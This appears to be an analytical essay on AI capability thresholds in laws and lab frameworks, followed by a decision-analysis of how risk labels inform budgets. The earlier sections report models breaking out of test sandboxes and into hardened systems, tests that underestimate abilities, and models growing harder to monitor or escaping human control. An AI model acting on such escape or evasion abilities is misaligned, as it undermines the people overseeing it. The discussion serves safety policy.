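New York amended its Act in 2026 to follow California's approach much more closely. The earlier text is still a useful comparison because it explicitly covered harm inflicted by a person who comes between the model and the harm. The developer was responsible for such harm only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

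Under California's law, the effect of human involvement depends on the type of harm. If a terrorist decides to build and release a weapon, the risk still counts if the model gave expert-level help. But if a criminal directs a model step by step in a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and kills 60 people, the attack might not count, because a person was supervising. The same attack would count if the model carried it out unsupervised. The law therefore distinguishes the two attacks by their source, even though the model's capability and the death toll are the same.

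Lawmakers may have wanted to exclude ordinary crimes in which AI is just another tool. That aim is reasonable, but human supervision is a poor way to identify those crimes. A criminal who could not have attacked the hospitals without the model used it as much more than an ordinary tool. New York's original criteria of contribution and foreseeability suit this case better, though a court would need more time and evidence to apply them.

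California's law takes account of what an AI model contributes to a weapons risk. It excludes risks from information that people could get in a substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model. Similarly, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021.

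### The case for testing ability first

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a developer can check it before anything goes wrong. For example, experts can watch a model break out of a browser on a test machine without waiting for a real cyberattack. Naming the ability in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after an expensive training run, that the result doesn't matter, though the company can still rewrite its policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August, just before it placed Astra at the Critical level, although it judged the model by the existing definition.

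Thresholds also depend only partly on who might cause harm. The finding that Astra can break into hardened systems matters whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile government or the model itself, and OpenAI didn't have to predict which it would be. This is useful when the likely source is unknown.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the High cyber threshold as vague and dependent on automation. A model might greatly increase what human hackers could do long before it automated their work, and so cause plenty of harm without reaching the threshold. The commentary considers misuse through a company's own service less serious, because small cases would probably come to light before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model. That defence doesn't work once anyone can download the model, or if the first serious case is already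 a catastrophe.

Critics can reply that a model's ability to cause harm does not make harm likely. A locksmith can open most front doors, but this does not worry the neighbours. If developers treated all capable models as equally dangerous, they would spend too much on models that nobody was likely to misuse and that had no tendency to misbehave.

A threshold works better as a signal that someone should measure the risk than as a measure of the risk itself, which weakens this objection. OpenAI requires a report on the risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to quantify it. OpenAI could also relax its own requirements if another developer released an equally capable model without comparable protections, provided that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that OpenAI announced the change and remained more protective than the other developer.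 The capability would be the same, but withholding it would prevent less harm.

### When tests miss an ability

A more damaging criticism is that a model may score below a threshold because the testers didn't try hard enough. After its first year with thresholds, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step and "best-of-N", in which testers take several answers and keep the best.

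The second technique can change a result completely. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10 per cent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail, but one who lets it try 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. An attacker also needs only one success, provided they can recognise a working answer.

Anthropic considered the risk from its gaps low and said it had started to track them. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. Both companies are right to be cautious, but this makes it harder to decide where to set the threshold. If tests tend to underestimate ability, the threshold should be some way below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy included a margin for a sixfold increase in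 scale, but the company later conceded that it couldn't predict confidently enough to know whether a test provided such a margin.

OpenAI's August statement about Astra offers a better approach. OpenAI started to act when it could no longer rule out that the model had the ability, rather than waiting for proof. This will cause some false alarms, and a delayed release costs money. But a developer that waits for proof may act too late on a model that does have the ability, and outsiders would bear most of the harm.

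### Harms with no single ability to test

Capability thresholds are least useful against harms that build up slowly. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic documents and found 13 categories of systemic risk from general-purpose AI, along with 50 factors that contribute to them. They concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. The abilities that OpenAI tracks overlap with their categories of control, security and warfare, but not with most of the others, such as damage to democracy, damage to the environment and the concentration of power. Uuk and colleagues didn't judge how plausible any of these risks were, so the length of their list isn't evidence that slow harms are worse than sudden ones.

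Developers deliberately leave out many of these harms. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure the ability and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of public trust would probably meet neither condition. SB 53 also excludes it, because the law requires the harm to come from a single incident. Chin chose three of his six catastrophic risks because AI companies typically test for the abilities behind them. The other three were gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

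Companies disagree about whether to include persuasion in their frameworks. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi was unconvinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and recalled that the first version had set a Critical threshold for content able to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation among its thresholds later that year. A company can define and test for persuasive ability, but it can't test in a laboratory how millions of conversations, each only slightly persuasive, would affect an election.

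A threshold based on reach might work better for harms like that. The AI Act already treats a model's reach as one factor that can make a risk systemic. A regulator could require a study of a system's social effects once the system had, say, 100 million users, even if its abilities were unremarkable.

The newest proposal instead moves towards a more general measure of ability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base shared thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower figure meaning better prediction. A model that gave every correct next word a probability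 of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time.

A threshold based on perplexity would be about as neutral as possible, since perplexity has nothing to do with who might cause harm or what the harm would be, but it would be hard to apply. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

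Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A system that did what people wanted would presumably let them stay in charge, so the argument is more convincing if the problem is that people could no longer tell whether the system was aligned. Capability would then be dangerous partly because people could not check the system's propensities. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and it wants a developer that passes the first limit to show that people can still monitor its models.

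## Measuring what each classification is worth to a decision

An official dividing a budget can measure what a label is worth by how much worse the best decision becomes without it, which may be not at all. To see whether a risk's source matters more than its effects, the official can compare the loss from leaving out each label. The answer applies only to that budget decision, and a prosecutor might get a different result.

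### Three chances to stop an extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a formula for measuring such losses. A risk can cause extinction only if it gets past prevention, response and resilience, so they write its probability as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and *e* is the chance that it kills everyone once it is global.

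Halving any of the three factors halves *p*. The effect of a fixed cut is harder to predict, because lowering *c* by 0.1 lowers *p* by 0.1 × *g* × *e*, which could be large or close to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they could halve each factor. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, so they would spend nothing on response and divide the money between deflecting asteroids and securing food.

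They favour spending on all three defences because each becomes harder to improve as more money goes into it. But a small budget might run out before it is worth funding a second defence.

### Removing the source label

The formula deals with one risk at a time, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between risks. An example with invented figures extends it to two pandemics. It ignores *e* and considers only the chance of a global catastrophe this century:

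| Pandemic | *c* | *g* | Risk (*c* × *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Deliberate | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The deliberate pandemic is less likely to start than the natural one but more likely to become global, perhaps because attackers would release the virus in several cities.

A government can fully fund one prevention programme, which halves *c* for one source, or split the money equally between two programmes, each of which then has half the effect. Full funding would lower the total risk by 0.001 in the natural case and by 0.002 in the deliberate case, so a government with the source label picks the deliberate case.

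Without the label, the government can't tell which programme deals with the larger risk. If it splits the money, it saves 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015. (Tossing a coin would save the same on average.) The source label is therefore worth 0.0005.

Now suppose that the same money could instead buy a general response measure, such as more hospital beds, that cuts both values of *g* by a share *r*. It would save 0.006*r*:

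| *r* | Saving from the general measure | Best saving with the source label | Best saving without it | Worth of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0 |

The label starts to lose value when *r* passes 1/4, because a government without it can then do better by buying the beds. Above 1/3, the beds are the best choice for everyone, so the source label is worth nothing. All-hazards planning makes the source irrelevant to a budget only if the shared measure is good enough for its price.

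*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang 2009) found a similar threshold in a model where a terrorist chooses how hard to attack. If all-hazards protection is cheap enough, the defender buys nothing else. As its price rises, the defender adds protection against either terrorism or natural disasters, whichever is more cost-effective. The defender stops buying all-hazards protection once it costs more than the two separate kinds together.

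The source label is also worth less if the first money spent on a programme does the most good. If half the funding reduced *c* by 29 per cent, so that two such reductions in a row halved it, splitting the money would save about 0.0018 and the label would be worth only about 0.0002.

### Adding a milder disease

Measuring the value of an effect label requires an example in which risks differ in their effects as well as their source. Suppose a second disease could also arise naturally or through an attack, with the same values of *c* but values of *g* one-tenth as large. Each prevention programme deals with one disease from one source. The response measure is now a vaccine that works against only one of the diseases, with *r* = 0.2.

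A government with both labels still stops attacks with the severe disease and saves 0.002. Without the effect label, it can't tell which disease is severe, so it splits the money between the two programmes that deal with attackers. That saves 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, so the effect label is worth 0.0009. Without the source label, it can't tell which of the severe disease's programmes deals with attackers, and it saves 0.0015 as before, so the source label is still worth 0.0005. The vaccine changes neither result, because it would save at most 0.0012 and the government would have to know which disease to aim it at.

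The effect label wins because the severe disease is ten times as risky as the mild one, while the deliberate cases are only twice as risky as the natural ones. If the diseases were equally severe, choosing the wrong one would cost nothing and the order would reverse:

| *g* of the second disease, compared with the first | Worth of the source label | Worth of the effect label |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
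| Half | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Equal | 0.0005 | 0 |

These results depend on the vaccine working against only one disease. A vaccine that worked against both would save 0.00132 in the first row, which would reduce the effect label's worth to 0.00068. In the last row it would save 0.0024, more than any prevention programme, and neither label would be worth anything.

The worth of one label also depends on whether the government has the other. With neither label, it would have to split the money four ways and would save only 0.000825. The effect label alone would add 0.000675 to this, and the source label alone would add 0.000275. Both gains are smaller than those in the first row, because knowing which disease is severe helps more if the government also knows which programme to fund against it.

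### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Decision analysts use the same reasoning to decide how much to spend on research, and they call the resulting improvement in a decision the value of information. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied it to global catastrophic risks by comparing a $7.5 billion programme to track and redirect asteroids with a year's food for everyone in the world, at a cost of $1.8 trillion.

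When Barrett counted only asteroids and comets, tracking them reduced the risk about 20 times as much per dollar as food did. Once he added nuclear war, food became about two and a half times as good as tracking because, like the shared food plan for darkened skies, it could help after a war as well as after an impact.

Barrett also estimated the most it would be worth paying to remove all the uncertainty in his model, which was $400 million without nuclear war and $2 billion with it. Without nuclear war, tracking was almost certainly a better buy than food, so research was unlikely to change the decision. With nuclear war included, tracking still had a 1 in 5 chance of being better.

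Barrett offers these figures as an illustration, based on rough assumptions. The model uses the same wide range for the effectiveness of food after a war as after an impact, and it leaves out budget limits. Those limits matter a great deal because the food costs 240 times as much as the tracking. An agency with 10 billion dollars could afford the tracking but less than 1 per cent of the food. But people could eat the stored food before it spoiled, so the true cost would be lower than 1.8 trillion dollars.

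### When the probabilities are wrong

A source label can lead to a worse decision if officials attach the wrong probability to it. In the two-pandemic example, suppose the true chance of a deliberate release is 0.005 instead of 0.02. The deliberate risk is then 0.001, half the natural risk. A government that still believed the old figure would spend everything on stopping attackers and reduce the total risk by 0.0005, while one with no source label would split the money and reduce it by 0.00075.

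Estimates for deliberate attacks are especially fragile because the attackers can respond. Zhuang and Bier (2007) show in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* that more spending on defence can lead attackers to put in less effort, because an attack has become less profitable, or more effort, to make up for their lower chance of success. A programme meant to halve *c* from 0.02 to 0.01 would save 0.001, no more than the programme against natural pandemics, if attackers put in enough extra effort to bring *c* back up to 0.015. It would save 0.003 if it discouraged them and *c* fell to 0.005. Zhuang and Bier say that the quantities in their model are often hard to estimate, and they don't expect anyone to base specific decisions on it.

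Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, recommends simple quantitative models that managers then review. For comparing labels, such models seem better than ranking risks in words. A critic can change the 0.02 to 0.005 and see that the decision reverses, which is much harder to do with a ranking of "high" and "medium".

### Catastrophes that affect each other

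The example treats the risks as separate, so their savings can be added together. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show how treating risks separately can lead to errors when the measures to avert them are very expensive. In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, now and in the future.

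Taken separately, each project is worth doing, since people would give up 40 per cent of consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other remained a threat. But they would give up only 60 per cent to avert both, not 80, because each sacrifice hurts more when they have less left. The best choice is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other. If two offices were each responsible for one source, both would recommend their own project, and the government would do too much.

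This objection is weaker for cheap measures. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning works for projects that are small compared with the economy, as long as there aren't too many of them. Barrett's asteroid programme would cost 250 million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of the economy.

Risks can also interact physically. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, was possible only because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights and caused congestion. Travel restrictions in a pandemic could slow research on a treatment, but might also make it harder for terrorists to act. A calculation that treats each source or each kind of damage separately will miss these effects.

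### The cost of using several axes

Even if both labels can be useful, recording everything creates many classes, because their number multiplies with every axis. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by seven origins, three ways of growing and five endgames, which makes 105 combinations. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents taken from the news, uses four levels of risk, seven domains and eight causal types. That makes 224 combinations if each incident belongs to only one domain, and more if incidents that belong to several are counted separately. A planner with a few dozen catastrophe scenarios would leave most of such a grid empty.

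Adding axes also increases the chance of error. If two people agree on 90 per cent of cases on each axis, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three axes in 73 per cent of cases. With seven axes, the figure is 48 per cent.

More categories can also distort people's estimates. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which people were biased towards assigning equal probability to each event the researchers listed. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

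The way categories are divided can also change how people allocate money. *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior* (Williams, Zax and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which graduate students divided financial aid between income brackets. The students gave 48 per cent of the aid to families with incomes of up to 75,000 dollars when those families formed a single bracket, and 96 per cent when they were split into several.

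By the same logic, a form with one line for pandemics and one for nuclear war would bias officials towards giving each half the budget. If the form split pandemics into four sources, equal shares for each line would give pandemics 80 per cent. Morgan and colleagues warn that categories also affect rankings. Splitting a risk can lower each part's rank while increasing the total money the risk receives.

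The bias does not appear everywhere. When Williams and colleagues asked people to share food tokens fairly between zoo animals, the grouping of the animals into boxes affected children's choices but had no detectable effect on adults'. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) questioned how robust one earlier experiment was, but not whether the bias exists. The bias seems most likely to matter when nobody knows what a fair or accurate division would be, which is usually the case with catastrophic risks.

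A planner can limit these drawbacks by building classes for a single purpose. *Economic dimensions of environmental and technological risk events* (1996) does this for effects on local economies. It combines source, speed of onset and type of impact in only five classes. For example, it separates technological accidents that damage property from those that harm people, but doesn't divide natural disasters this way.

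### How reliably people apply the labels

A label is worth less if people often misapply it. If the government in the first example identified the deliberate case correctly 90 per cent of the time, the source label would be worth 0.0004 instead of 0.0005. At 50 per cent it would be worth nothing. In the example with the milder disease, an effect label that was right 78 per cent of the time would be worth about as much as a source label that was always right. The more reliable label can therefore be the better one to use, even if the other would be worth more if both were always right.

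Catastrophes are too rare to show which label people apply more reliably, but researchers have tested similar labels on AI incidents and risks. They usually report a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be much lower than the raw percentage of agreement. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two people checked company filings for four types of risk and agreed 95.5 per cent of the time about risks to reputation. Kappa for that type was only 0.75, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 82 per cent agreement. Across the four types, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.82.

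*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) offers some support for classifying by effect. Two coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. However, their agreement was also only moderate on which incidents were the worst cases, and a budget depends more on severity than on any other part of an effect label.

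Investigators can agree on causes more easily when they have good records and clear rules. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted faults in a working AI service into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures. They first refined their rules on a pilot sample, and a later check of 31 incidents gave an agreement score (kappa) of 0.89. The engineers were diagnosing their own kind of system, an advantage that a historian of pandemics lacks.

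*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an outside engineer classified 20 out of 20 incidents the same way. The sample is small, and two people who agreed only 86 per cent of the time would still match on all 20 about one time in 20. Some incidents also fitted two classes. When an AI system invented legal citations, the mechanism was a false output and the consequence was legal liability. Both people chose the consequence, but others might not, so a scheme that mixes causes and consequences needs a rule for such cases.

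### Deciding before the source is known

Sometimes the label isn't available. Slattery and colleagues worked from written descriptions, with no emergency, and still lacked the information to classify 136 of their AI risks by cause. Officials facing a new outbreak may know much less.

By then the outbreak has started, so *c* no longer matters. In the first example, natural outbreaks are five times as likely to start as deliberate ones, so there is a 1 in 6 chance that an outbreak of unknown source is deliberate. Its chance of becoming global is the average of the two values of *g*, weighted by how often each kind of outbreak starts:

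(5/6 × 0.02) + (1/6 × 0.20) = 0.05

Suppose closing the borders is justified only if that chance is above 10 per cent. Officials who don't know the source should keep the borders open, because 5 per cent is too low. If they learned that the outbreak was an attack, the chance would rise to 20 per cent and they should close the borders. Classifying the outbreak by source would then be useful even after prevention had failed, because it would help officials predict the effects. But if doctors had already found patients in several distant cities, officials might have enough evidence to close the borders without knowing the source.
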